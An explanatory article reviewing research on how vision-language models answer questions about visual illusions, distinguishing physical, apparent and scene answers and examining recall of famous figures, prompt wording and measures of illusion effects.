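# Should vision-language models report what an image contains or how it looks to people?

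## Illusions and the different true answers to one question

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two straight lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft, as on an arrowhead. On the other they splay outwards, and nearly everyone sees that line as longer. Measuring the lines doesn't change how they look. The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described the effect in 1889, and Amir and Firestone (2025) write in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that there have been thousands of experimental studies of it since.

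The figure can also be used to test vision-language models (VLMs), AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. If a VLM is asked which line is longer, two answers are defensible. "Neither" is the physical answer, which is true of the image's measured lengths, angles and pixel values. "The one with the splayed fins" is the apparent answer, which matches how the image looks to most people. An engineer checking a drawing wants the physical answer, but the apparent answer is also useful. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who says "the larger red circle" about two circles of equal size. A machine can tell which circle the person means only if it can work out which one looks larger.

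### One picture, three readings

Bare lines and circles allow only these two answers. A picture of a place allows a third, the scene answer, which is true of the three-dimensional objects it depicts. Shinozaki and colleagues show the difficulty with a picture of cars from *IllusionVQA* (2024), a test set of illusions and hard-to-interpret scenes for VLMs. Every car covers the same area of the image, but some are farther from the viewer. The question is "Which car is the largest?"

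If the question is about the image, the answer is "none of them", because the cars are equal when measured on the page. *IllusionVQA* counts this physical answer as correct.

If the question is about looks, the answer is "the farthest one", and the effect can be very strong. In *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing*, Altan, Boyaci and colleagues (2025) showed sixteen people two cars on a photograph of a road and repeatedly had them choose the larger one, while a program resized one of the cars in response to their choices. They calculated from the point where the choices split evenly that the far car looked 82% larger than a near car of the same size. The difference was 6% for plain rectangles between two converging lines (the Ponzo illusion).

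If the question is about the street, the answer is again "the farthest one", this time because of geometry. An object of height *H* at distance *D* from a camera has the height *h* = *fH*/*D* in the photograph, where *f* is a constant of the camera. If two cars have the same *h*, their real heights are proportional to their distances. If the nearest car is 10 metres away and the farthest is 30 metres away, the farthest must be three times as tall.

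So the apparent answer and the scene answer are worded the same way. A VLM that replies "the farthest car" may have responded to the picture much as people do, or it may have used perspective to work out real sizes, and the reply alone isn't enough to tell which. Asking how much larger the car is would sometimes distinguish the two, since the geometry gives a ratio that depends only on the distances. The human data are ambiguous in a similar way. Altan and colleagues asked participants to report the larger target without specifying whether they meant larger on the screen or larger on the road, so some of the 82% may reflect judgements about real cars. The figure of only 18% for rectangles on a road photograph is consistent with this, although cars also have a familiar size and rectangles do not.

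The scene answer concerns the street as depicted, and in that street the far car is enormous. One might object that no real street contains a car three times as tall as its neighbour, and that a sensible viewer would conclude that someone had pasted in copies, but that concerns how the picture was made. The vision scientist Michael Bach supports the scene answer in *Size Constancy*, a web demonstration that places three copies of one car photo at different depths in a lattice bridge. The cars seem to grow with distance, and Bach calls this "quite a correct perceptual outcome". He therefore disagrees with the psychologist Richard Gregory's older label for the effect, "inappropriate constancy".

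Which answers agree depends on the picture. In a photograph of a straight railway line, the rails converge on the page and also appear to converge, so the physical and apparent answers agree. The scene answer differs because the actual rails are parallel.

Psychologists faced this ambiguity long before VLMs existed, and they handled it through the instructions they gave participants. In *Psychological Experiments and Phenomenal Experience in Size and Shape Constancy*, Hatfield (2014) describes experiments in which people match a tilted shape to one on a page of candidates. "Apparent" instructions ask for the shape as it looks to them, "objective" instructions ask for the shape they believe the object has, and "projective" instructions ask for the shape it would cast on a flat plane facing the viewer. The three instructions correspond fairly well to the apparent, scene and physical answers,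 respectively.

The instructions only work on people who grasp the distinction. Hatfield reports a study by the psychologist Carl Granrud, who had children between 5 and 10 judge the sizes of objects 6.1 and 61 metres away. At 61 metres, children who knew that things look smaller in the distance were right on average under objective instructions and gave sizes that were too small under apparent ones. Children who lacked that knowledge gave sizes that were much too small, and the instructions made no difference. It is not yet known whether VLMs grasp the distinction. Shinozaki and colleagues use abstract figures to avoid the scene answer and name the wanted feature in the prompt, but they concede having no independent evidence that the models robustly master the difference between "appears" and "is".

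### Why people see illusions, and why knowing about them does not help

The cars picture illustrates a common problem in vision. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone does not determine the object's size. The visual system uses context to estimate the distance, then rescales the retinal size to match. *The contribution of linear perspective cues and texture gradients* describes two cues that suggest depth: lines that converge, and surfaces whose stones or tiles get smaller towards the top of the image. Vision scientists call the result of this rescaling size constancy. Bach remarks that without it, a person walking away from us would appear to shrink.

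This rescaling can go wrong on a flat page. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* that everything printed on a page lies at about the same real distance from the eye. Correcting for depth therefore distorts the comparison of sizes. People make similar inferences about lighting and objects. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of identical luminance look different because one of them lies in a depicted shadow. People also see a half-covered shape as a whole shape behind a cover.

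Gregory extended the depth explanation to the Müller-Lyer lines. He proposed that the fins resemble the edges that meet at the corner of a room or building, so people see the shaft at a size that fits the implied depth. There are many other proposals. Some researchers hold that people average the length of the shaft with that of the whole figure, others that the fins distort the eye movements people use to scan the lines, and others explain the illusion by the statistics of natural scenes. Amir and Firestone report that the field still lacks a complete explanation and that researchers increasingly suspect several mechanisms act at once.

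Measuring the lines does not remove the illusion, whatever its cause. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built a theory on this fact. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) calls a process cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals alter what it computes in a way that makes logical sense given what the person knows. Solving a crossword is penetrable because the solver's answers change to fit new facts. On this view, early vision, which delivers the shapes and surfaces of a scene, is impenetrable. Knowledge can act before it, by directing attention to one place or property, and after it, when the person decides what the thing is, but the belief that the lines are equal cannot change early vision itself. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines therefore still sees them as unequal while believing they are equal, and can report either answer, depending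 on the question.

Long practice seems to help people resist some illusions in a way that information alone does not. Wincza and colleagues showed illusion figures to 44 experts (radiologists, trainee radiologists and reporting radiographers) and 107 students. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a ring of small circles makes the circle inside it look larger, and a ring of large circles makes it look smaller. In the test, one central circle really was larger, but the rings biased people towards choosing the other. The experts picked the larger circle 49% of the time and the students 29%. The experts also did better on the Ponzo illusion, and on the Müller-Lyer illusion when the real difference was large. Radiography students did no better than psychology students, which suggests that the advantage comes from practising radiology, though with twelve people in each group this evidence is weak. Pylyshyn's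 theory can accommodate these results, because Wincza and colleagues suspect that the experts have learned to disregard irrelevant surroundings, and attention is one of the two places where the theory allows training to have an effect.

### How a VLM gets from pixels to an answer

In a typical VLM, an image passes through three components. The first, the vision encoder, turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). It usually cuts the image into square patches and makes one vector from each, so an image 336 pixels on a side, cut into patches 14 pixels on a side, becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The encoder then updates each vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch containing part of a line can also carry information about the fins at the line's far end. The second component, the connector, is usually a small network that converts these vectors into the format the language model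 uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and produces the reply one word or word-piece at a time.

No part of a VLM measures length directly. For a VLM to find out from the image that two lines are equal, its encoder must preserve their lengths in a usable form, and its language model must extract and compare them. The language model can also answer without doing this, because some of the text it was trained on is about the Müller-Lyer illusion.

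Developers train these components on huge collections of images paired with text, much of it from the web, and then on questions with written answers. Most of that text comes directly or indirectly from people, who describe pictures in different ways. Captions for holiday photographs describe the place and how it looks rather than the measurements of the print, so training on them favours apparent or scene answers. A textbook page showing the Müller-Lyer figure nearly always includes the fact that the lines are equal in length, which favours the physical answer, at least for that figure. Some training sets also contain labels based on measurements, such as the coordinates of a box around each object, and these too favour the physical answer.

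There is evidence that training labels can determine whether a network gives the physical or the apparent answer. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Kubota and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks, an older type of image-processing network, on human judgements of illusions. The networks learned to give the apparent answer, and in some cases they showed a stronger illusion than people do. The paper also cites networks trained without such labels, only to name objects in ordinary photographs, that still responded to some brightness and size illusions roughly as people do. An apparent answer from a VLM may therefore come from the words it learned or from the way it processes images, and a physical answer may come from the image or from a textbook in its training data.

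### Inducers, control images and altered illusions

Experimenters tell these sources apart by changing the figure. The fins on the Müller-Lyer lines are the inducers, the part of an illusion figure that causes the misperception. If experimenters remove the fins and leave the two shafts unchanged, they get a control image. If they keep the fins but make one shaft actually longer than the other, they get an altered illusion. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) used this figure, with shafts of radically different lengths. Ullman calls such images "illusion-illusions", while Shinozaki and colleagues call theirs "fake illusions".

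| Version of the Müller-Lyer figure | Physical answer | Apparent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: equal shafts, with fins | Equal | The line with splayed fins is longer |
| Control image: equal shafts, no fins | Equal | Equal |
| Altered illusion: the shaft with splayed fins is much longer | The line with splayed fins is longer | The line with splayed fins is longer |

On the original figure, "equal" is physically correct and "the splayed one" correctly describes how the lines look. On the altered figure, the physical and apparent answers are the same, so a model that calls the lines equal is wrong on both readings. The most likely explanation is recall, meaning that the model answered from knowledge of the famous figure instead of from the image.

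As Ullman notes, a model might call the altered lines equal because it calls any two lines equal, regardless of the fins or the figure's fame. To rule this out, each altered figure needs a control image with the same unequal shafts and no fins. If a model compares the bare shafts correctly but makes a mistake when the fins are added, the fins caused the mistake.

The apparent column in such a table describes how the figures look to people, so it needs to be checked with people. When Shinozaki and colleagues showed their figures to 52 participants, only 28.9% saw a difference in the Ponzo lines, so the researchers dropped that illusion from the set. This is not very surprising, since Altan and colleagues found that the plain Ponzo lines produced only a weak illusion.

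It also matters which line the experimenter lengthens. In the table, the lengthened line is the one the fins make look longer. Wincza and colleagues mostly lengthened the line that the fins make look shorter. When it was 28% or 36% longer, the students picked it as the longer one 87% of the time. If the difference is small enough, people still choose the line that is really shorter, so the altered illusion has two defensible answers, like the original.

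## How the wording of the question changes the answer

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first test set that pairs illusion pictures with questions in ordinary language. It has 100 images of five types, and in each image two objects look different to people although their pixels are identical. In colour constancy, a ship still looks red under a blue filter. In colour assimilation, a patch takes on some of the colour next to it, and in colour contrast it shifts away from the colour around it. In the other two types, which are geometrical, neighbouring shapes (the Ebbinghaus circles) or depth cues (the Ponzo lines) change how large something looks.

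In one of the four tasks, the same-different task, the model saw two images, one with the inducers that create the illusion and one without, and had to answer for each whether the two objects were the same. Zhang and colleagues counted the result as humanlike if the model answered "same" without the inducers and "different" with them, and as no illusion if it answered "same" both times. If it answered "different" without the inducers, they marked the case as not applicable because the model had failed a plain comparison.

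The questions in the other three tasks assumed the apparent answer. In one, the model had to say whether the ball that looks blue was on the left or the right. In another, it had to choose the word that described a given object, and in the last, it had to draw a box around an object such as "the smaller orange ball". Each question came with two images, the original and a flipped one in which the answer changed sides, and a model scored only if its answers matched people's on both.

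Agreement with human perception was low across twelve versions of four model families. On same-different questions, 15.6% of results were humanlike and 35.4% showed no illusion. The rest, about half, were not applicable, mostly because the models failed to identify two identical objects as identical. The best model scored 14.0% when asked to choose the object, 11.2% when asked to describe it and 44.5% when asked to draw a box around it.

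The first two of those scores are worse than guessing. A model that picks at random between two options on each of the two images will match people on both 25% of the time. A model that always answers "left" scores zero, as does one that consistently picks the object people would not. Since "neither" was not an option, the low scores are not evidence that the models detected that the objects were equal.

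Agreement rose with model size. The smallest version of one family, Unified-IO, gave 33 humanlike results on the same-different task, and the largest gave 142. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the patterns in human-made data, including traces of the illusions people have. The evidence is thin because they could test only four sizes in each of two families, and in a third family, LLaVA, agreement fell slightly with size. The trend has not held up in newer models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions and found that larger versions tended to give the physical answer more often. GPT-5 gave it on 92% of the original figures, compared with 46% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

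Zhang and colleagues wrote several paraphrases of each question to reduce the effect of a model's sensitivity to phrasing. That sensitivity can be large. Sun and colleagues asked about each figure twice, once whether two things were the same and once whether they were different. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, contradicted itself 47% of the time by giving the same yes or no answer to both questions. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) describes an earlier test of 12 models on pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the duck-rabbit. Most changes to the image had little effect, but small changes to the prompt could change which animal a model reported. Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026), in *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*, list question wording and answer options among the confounds in illusion tests.

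### Eight ways to ask about one picture

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) varied the wording of the question and kept the pictures fixed. The pictures are 300 new drawings of 25 classic illusions. Each illusion has an ordinary version, a control version without the elements that induce the illusion, and a reversed version. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for instance, the splayed fins move to the other line. Each version comes in four drawings that vary in colour, size, line width and position.

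Thirteen of the illusions require a comparison between two sides, and the other twelve require a yes or no answer, for example on whether the lines look parallel. Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways. The eight versions below are for two Müller-Lyer lines, one above the other, where the top line looks longer.

| Wording | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| False hint | A statement that the bottom line is slightly longer, then "Even so, which line looks longer?" |
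| Neutral | "Which line looks longer?" |
| Warning | Advice not to be fooled by appearances, then the question of which line looks longer |
| Physical fact | "Which line is actually longer?" |
| Illusion | A statement that the picture is an illusion, then the question about looks |
| Kind | A statement that it is an illusion of length, then the question about looks |
| Name | The name of the illusion, then the question about looks |
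| Truth | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" |

Only the physical-fact wording is a question about what is physically in the image. The other seven are questions about how the picture looks, and they differ in what the model is told first.

Watanabe tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and on. With thinking on, a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it doesn't have to. Haiku wrote out its reasoning in 99% of these calls and Sonnet in 31%. Watanabe phrased each wording in three ways and sent each phrasing 16 times with each image. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four settings, or 460,800 in all.

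### Two measures of an illusion

The simplest statistic is the share of illusion answers, meaning the answers that the illusion predicts. By itself it can mislead. A model with a habit of saying "top" would seem to fall for every illusion that favours the top line. For the two-sided illusions Watanabe therefore uses a measure called *D*, which ignores "same" and looks only at side answers, the ones that name a side:

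*D* = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

The count pools the ordinary and reversed images. Suppose a model names a side 100 times on ordinary Müller-Lyer images and 100 times on reversed ones. If it always says "top", it names the illusion side 100 times on the ordinary images and never on the reversed ones, so *D* = 100/200 = 0.5. If it always names the line with the splayed fins, *D* = 200/200 = 1. A value of 0.5 means the inducers have no effect on which side the model names. On the Müller-Lyer images, Sonnet scored 1.00 under the neutral wording, with or without thinking. Haiku without thinking scored 0.47, so the fins had almost no effect on its choice.

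Because *D* leaves out "same" answers, it can be high even when a model rarely reports the illusion. If a model answers "same" 95 times and names the illusion side 5 times, *D* is still 1. Watanabe counts a *D* as evidence of an illusion only if at least 10% of the answers name a side.

*D* cannot be used for yes/no questions, which have no sides to swap. For these Watanabe computes a stimulus effect:

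stimulus effect = share of illusion answers on illusion images − share of illusion answers on control images

In the Hering figure, for example, two straight parallel lines lie across a fan of radiating lines and look bowed. Under the neutral wording, Sonnet without thinking gave the illusion answer on every illusion image and on no control image, so the effect is 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00.

The Ouchi pattern is a disc of small rectangles on a background of rectangles turned the other way, and people see the disc drift. In the control image, all the rectangles point the same way and nothing seems to move. Sonnet reported movement in almost every illusion image, but also in almost every control image, so the effect is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.00. Without the control images, this result would look as strong as the Hering result, where Sonnet reported bowing in every figure.

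### "Is" and "looks"

When asked for the physical fact, Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer (0.4% of the time without thinking and 0.6% with thinking). Haiku gave it 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with thinking.

To check whether the models simply say "same" about everything, Watanabe made one line 10% longer, or one disc 10% larger, in some control images without inducers. Under the neutral wording, Haiku without thinking picked the larger one 77% of the time, and the other three settings did so 99% or 100% of the time. This shows that the models can compare bare lines, but not that they compared the lines with fins, where a correct "same" could still come from recall.

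When the question was about how the picture looked, the models gave the illusion answer again. They gave it no less often when the prompt said that the picture was an illusion, or gave the illusion's type or name. Even when the prompt stated the truth, illusion answers made up 71% of Haiku's answers without thinking and 81% with thinking, and 89% of Sonnet's answers without thinking and 87% with thinking.

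The 71% is the least informative of these figures. In the two-sided illusions, Haiku without thinking had a mean *D* of 0.55 after the truth, which is close to the value for no effect, so it named sides without regard to the inducers. Sonnet with thinking had a mean *D* of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96). Its mean stimulus effect on the yes/no illusions was smaller and less certain, at 0.33 (interval 0.08 to 0.57).

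Watanabe calls an illusion stimulus-driven if the interval for its *D* lies wholly above 0.5 or the interval for its stimulus effect lies wholly above zero. After the models had been given the truth, 16 of the 25 illusions met this test for Sonnet with thinking on and 13 with it off. For Haiku, the counts were 14 and 6. Chance alone would produce about one. Twelve illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, checker-shadow and Hering figures, met the test for Sonnet in both settings and for Haiku with thinking on. However, each illusion's result is based on eight drawings, four ordinary and four reversed.

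Watanabe compares this with Pylyshyn's case of the person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees them as unequal, but adds that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data fit either explanation. A model that perceived the lines accurately could still apply the textbook sentence that the line with splayed fins looks longer, by checking which line has the splayed fins. It would score *D* = 1 on every drawing, ordinary or reversed, and would continue to do so after being told the truth, because the textbook sentence remains true. *D* therefore rules out a preference for one side and a rote answer such as "the top one", but not a learned rule applied to the picture.

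The effect of thinking fits the learned rule rather well. Under the neutral wording, Haiku's mean *D* was 0.54 without thinking and 0.79 with it. The vision encoder processes the image the same way in both cases, so if the illusion arose there, Haiku would probably not need written reasoning for the inducers to affect its answers. Watanabe also reports that in a preliminary check, the models identified the illusion and its usual answer in their reasoning before reaching a reply. But this evidence is not decisive, since Sonnet scored 1.00 on several illusions without thinking.

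### The warning and the false hint

Among the wordings that ask about looks, only the warning reduced the illusion answers, and it did so most strongly with thinking on. This is surprising, because saying that the two lines are the same length gives a model more information than a general caution about appearances. The most likely explanation is that the warning changes what the questioner seems to want. Someone who says "don't be fooled" and then asks which line looks longer is probably hoping to hear "neither", whereas someone who gives the true lengths and then asks "even so" already has the physical answer and must want to know how the lines look. If so, the models were responding to what the questioner seemed to want, and information about the figure made little difference.

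Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge "exclusively on direct visual perception" of the image. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 84 percentage points on the original size illusions, where it mostly stopped giving the physical answer, and rose by 64 points on the altered ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched the model from relying on memory to looking at the image. They do not test whether the model instead took "direct visual perception" as a request for the apparent answer. Altered illusions with an obvious real difference cannot distinguish these explanations, because their physical and apparent answers agree.

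Watanabe used the false hint to test whether a plain statement could override the picture. The prompt always named the side opposite the illusion as the larger one. When the models chose a side, they still tended to choose the illusion side, with *D* between 0.81 and 0.87. The control images give some idea of how readily the models follow such hints, because there the hint named a side at random and no inducers competed with it. On those images, Sonnet chose the hinted side 84% of the time. So Sonnet tends to follow the hint unless the inducers point the other way.

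The same reasoning fails for Haiku without thinking. On the control images, it named the side the hint had not mentioned 69% of the time, apparently because it read "even so" as a contrast. The hint on the illusion images always named the side opposite the illusion, so a habit of contradicting the hint would by itself produce illusion answers.

### Illusions that failed

Some of the best-known figures had no measurable effect. After the truth had been stated, responses to the Jastrow and vertical-horizontal illusions were not stimulus-driven in any setting, and responses to the Ponzo illusion were stimulus-driven only for Haiku with thinking. These three results don't deserve equal weight.

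In the Jastrow illusion, two identical curved strips lie one above the other and one looks longer. The models were able to compare the strips, since they made no errors on the control images, including those with a real 10% difference. Under the neutral wording, when Sonnet without thinking picked one strip as longer, it picked the one that people see as longer only 23% of the time. This seems to be a real difference from people, provided that these drawings produce the illusion in people.

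The results for the vertical-horizontal illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a level one, are much less informative. Even in the control images, the models called equal lines equal in only 57% of answers, and Watanabe is unsure what people would see in the reversed version. The plain Ponzo lines barely fool people either, so a model that shows no Ponzo effect may not differ much from a person looking at the same drawing.

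Three other yes/no illusions failed in the same way as the Ouchi pattern: the Fraser spiral (a set of circles that looks like a spiral), the Pinna-Brelstaff rings (which seem to turn) and the Kanizsa triangle (whose edges people see although they aren't drawn). For all four figures, the models gave the illusion answer for the control images at least 90% of the time. Sonnet reported the Kanizsa triangle more often in the control images, where the corner pieces face outwards and people see no triangle. The scintillating grid, in which people see dark dots flicker at the crossings, also had an effect near zero under the neutral wording, but in this case because the models almost never reported the flicker, with or without the inducers.

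The rotating-snakes figure, a still image of patterned rings that seem to turn, falls between these cases. The models described the control image as rotating in at least 92% of answers, which suggests that they recognised the figure. But the order of light and dark patches determines which way the rings seem to turn. Sonnet with thinking named the right direction nearly every time (*D* = 0.99 under the neutral wording). Without thinking, it scored only 0.61, and Haiku named the same direction regardless of the drawing. Recalling a rule about light and dark patches and then working through it would explain this pattern.

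### People and other developers' models

Watanabe had no human participants and took the expected direction of each illusion from the literature, but other research suggests how people respond when asked about the physical fact. In *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023) had 250 people judge ten kinds of illusion as fast as they could without making errors. Participants had to pick which of two targets really was longer, larger or lighter. The inducers, the parts of the image that create the illusion, still caused errors, and stronger inducers caused more. Asking people for the physical fact therefore does not remove the illusion, whereas Watanabe's models behaved almost as if it did.

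The comparison is not quite fair, because Makowski and colleagues' participants were in a hurry and had no "same" option. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, made a closer comparison by redrawing those illusions with the same software and giving them to models from three developers. Chen asked questions such as "Which red line is longer?", without "looks" or "actually", and measured the illusion effect as the error rate when the inducers mislead minus the error rate when they help. Claude Opus 5.5 showed 1% of the human effect, GPT-6 Sol 8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. So Anthropic's models are not the only ones that show little of the illusion effect when asked a plain question.

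Chen also asked the models what percentage of adults would choose each option. The illusion effect computed from these estimates was 65% of the human effect for Sol, 76% for Opus and 85% for Gemini. Telling the models to answer as a young adult raised the effect in Gemini's own answers from 20% to 84% of the human value, but barely changed the answers of Opus and Sol. Chen attributes Gemini's change to recall of how people err, and the mistakes in the estimates support this. Gemini and Sol predicted almost no error on the Poggendorff figure, a slanted line interrupted by a bar, although the figure misleads people badly. Opus and Gemini estimated the weak Zöllner illusion to be four to five times as strong as it is.

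Wording shifts people's answers too, though it is unclear by how much. *Development of size constancy in children* (Kavšek, 2026) pooled studies in which children matched the size of a distant object. On average, the children chose sizes 4% too small when asked for the real size and 85% too small when asked for the apparent size. Much of this gap comes from two older studies by Piaget and Lambercier, and without them the effect of the instructions is quite small.

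Two features of Watanabe's prompts may have made the models' switch look sharper than it would be in ordinary use. "Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages the model to name a line rather than answer "same", so the 71% to 89% after the truth was stated may be too high. The wording is less likely to have affected the direction of the answers, because *D* leaves out "same" and, for Sonnet with thinking, was nearly as high (0.81) under the neutral wording, which has no "even so". The models also had to answer in one word, which ruled out the reply that a person who knows the figure would probably give, that the top line looks longer but the two are equal. Chen's models could give both answers in a single reply, by picking the line that really was longer and estimating how many adults would pick the other.

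## Recognising a famous figure instead of looking at the image

A VLM that calls the lines in the textbook Müller-Lyer figure equal is right whether it compared them, recalled the figure or calls any two lines equal. Its replies to other versions of the figure can show which of these happened:

| How the model answers | Original: equal lines, fins | Control: equal lines, no fins | Control: unequal lines, no fins | Altered illusion: unequal lines, fins |
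|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lines | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Recalls the stock answer when it recognises the figure | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Always answers "same" | Same | Same | Same | Same |

A convincing test therefore needs the images in both of the last two columns.

### Look-alikes and altered figures

In December 2024 Ullman tried this with ten illusions on eight models. Some of the look-alikes had a real difference in place of the illusory one, such as a grid with actual grey blobs at its crossings, where the original only makes people see blobs. Others replaced a trick picture with an ordinary one, such as a plain duck instead of the duck-rabbit. Ullman scored a reply 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 if it didn't. The scoring was lenient for the real illusions, where a model could either give the apparent answer or explain that the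 picture was an illusion.

A model that relies on recall should do well on the illusions and badly on the look-alikes. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, showed this pattern and treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five did better on the look-alikes, but Ullman doesn't attribute this to better perception. Their scores were closer to those of a model that gives one fixed answer to every version of a picture.

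When Ullman opened the question with "In the following visual illusion", the leading models called all or nearly all of the look-alikes illusions. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since a cooperative reader might also take the questioner's word for it. It is more puzzling that the leading models sometimes called the control pictures illusions too. These were simple figures meant only to check that a model could judge brightness or straightness, and they contain little of the famous figure to recognise. The wording alone may have prompted the answer, because "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is close to the textbook question about the checker-shadow illusion.

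Ullman used one look-alike per illusion, scored the replies by himself and tested no people. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used more images and first checked that the models knew the illusions. When shown the original versions of six classic figures, all five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) correctly gave each illusion's name, the question usually asked about it and the stock answer.

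The main test had 396 images, half of them originals and half altered to reverse the right answer. Whichever version they saw, the models gave the answer that was right for the original about three times out of four. They averaged 50.87% on yes/no questions overall but 23.74% on the altered images, which implies about 78% on the originals. Guessing would have scored about 50% on both.

The problem also occurs outside illusions. Vo and colleagues added a leg to pictures of animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo. The models counted the animals' legs correctly only 2% of the time. Across all the subjects tested, removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. One would expect this improvement if resemblance to something familiar triggers the stock answer.

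Their test with patterned grids complicates this explanation. They drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one odd cell. The grids were new, so no model could have memorised them, yet models counted the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of the wrong counts fit the surrounding pattern. Models can evidently miss an oddity by extrapolating from the rest of the picture, so a wrong answer about an altered image does not necessarily come from recall. Recall is still the better explanation for the altered Müller-Lyer figure, because nothing in that picture suggests that the lines are equal.

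### The textbook pair of answers

Shinozaki and colleagues asked two questions about each picture, one about fact ("Which red circle is bigger?") and one about appearance ("Which red circle appears bigger?"). The possible answers were left, right or the same. For the original Ebbinghaus figure, the correct answers are "the same" to the first question and "left" to the second. For the fake, in which the left circle really is bigger, the correct answer to both is "left".

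The 52 human participants got the same instructions as the models. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of the original illusions. People's most common answers to both questions were correct for 62.5%, or 10 of 16 images. For the other six, which were mainly colour illusions, their most common answer to the factual question was wrong. Taken alone, this result would suggest that GPT-4o saw the pictures more accurately than people did.

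On the matching fakes, the order reversed: people got 100% and GPT-4o got 14.3%. Shinozaki and colleagues counted only the 21 fakes whose originals GPT-4o had got fully right, so 14.3% is three figures. This selection suits their purpose of finding out where the model's correct answers had come from, but the result is not GPT-4o's accuracy on fakes in general. On 17 of the other 18 fakes, GPT-4o correctly reported how the figure looked but got the fact wrong, as if it were still answering about the original.

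The control images partly support the recall explanation for GPT-4o. Without the inducers, it got 11 of the 21 right instead of three. The inducers therefore account for eight of its failures, but it still failed on ten figures that had no inducers to recognise. The inducers hardly mattered for Claude 3.5, which got none of its 17 fakes right and only two of the 17 controls.

Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to call two things the same. That doesn't fit Claude's errors very well, because a general habit of saying "same" would have made both answers wrong. On the other 15 controls, Claude answered the question about looks correctly and got only the fact wrong. The instructions are a more likely cause. The wording, to report the actual feature "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", implies that appearances are misleading here. Claude may therefore have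 treated the picture as an illusion, much as Ullman's models did with some of the plain control pictures.

### Measuring what the inducers add

Sun and colleagues quantified the comparison between figures with and without inducers. Their test set, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions with 870 original images. Each original has altered versions at ten strengths, and every image has a matching control without the inducers. A model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly both when asked whether the two things being compared are the same and when asked whether they are different, so random answers would score about 25%.

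The number is called the illusion multiplier:

*R* = |*I*(original) − *I*(altered)| / (|*C*(original) − *C*(altered)| + 0.001)

*I* is accuracy on the images with inducers and *C* is accuracy on their controls. The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction is the change in accuracy with inducers when the targets really differ, and the bottom is the same change without inducers. If *R* is above 1, the inducers make the change larger, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of memory.

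GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones, a fall of 87.27 points. On the controls, its score fell 44.31 points, from 96.55% to 52.24%. So *R* = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, the highest of the 15 models, all released in 2025.

| Model | Illusions: original → altered (%) | Fall | Controls: original → altered (%) | Fall | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 → 4.45 | 87.27 | 96.55 → 52.24 | 44.31 | 1.97 |
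| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 → 27.55 | 40.38 | 88.97 → 49.17 | 39.80 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 → 15.55 | 62.38 | 89.31 → 24.17 | 65.14 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 → 14.07 | 8.34 | 74.48 → 10.72 | 63.76 | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides vision in GPT-5, that the two compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and that the Qwen models, which all have an *R* below 1, are limited by their vision. The conclusion about GPT-5 is well supported, because the model recognised about half of the real differences when the targets stood alone and almost none when the inducers were present.

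The low values are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on only 16% of the altered illusions. Its *R* is below 1 because it did nearly as badly on the altered controls, so it mostly failed to report real differences whether or not inducers were present. A low *R* doesn't rule out that such a model might rely on recall as heavily as GPT-5 if its vision were better.

The formula also doesn't reflect the direction of the change, so the multiplier is only informative alongside the accuracies used to calculate it. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on the size illusions. It scored 20% on the originals and 67% on the altered figures. Recall would produce the opposite pattern, but the model still has an *R* of 1.15.

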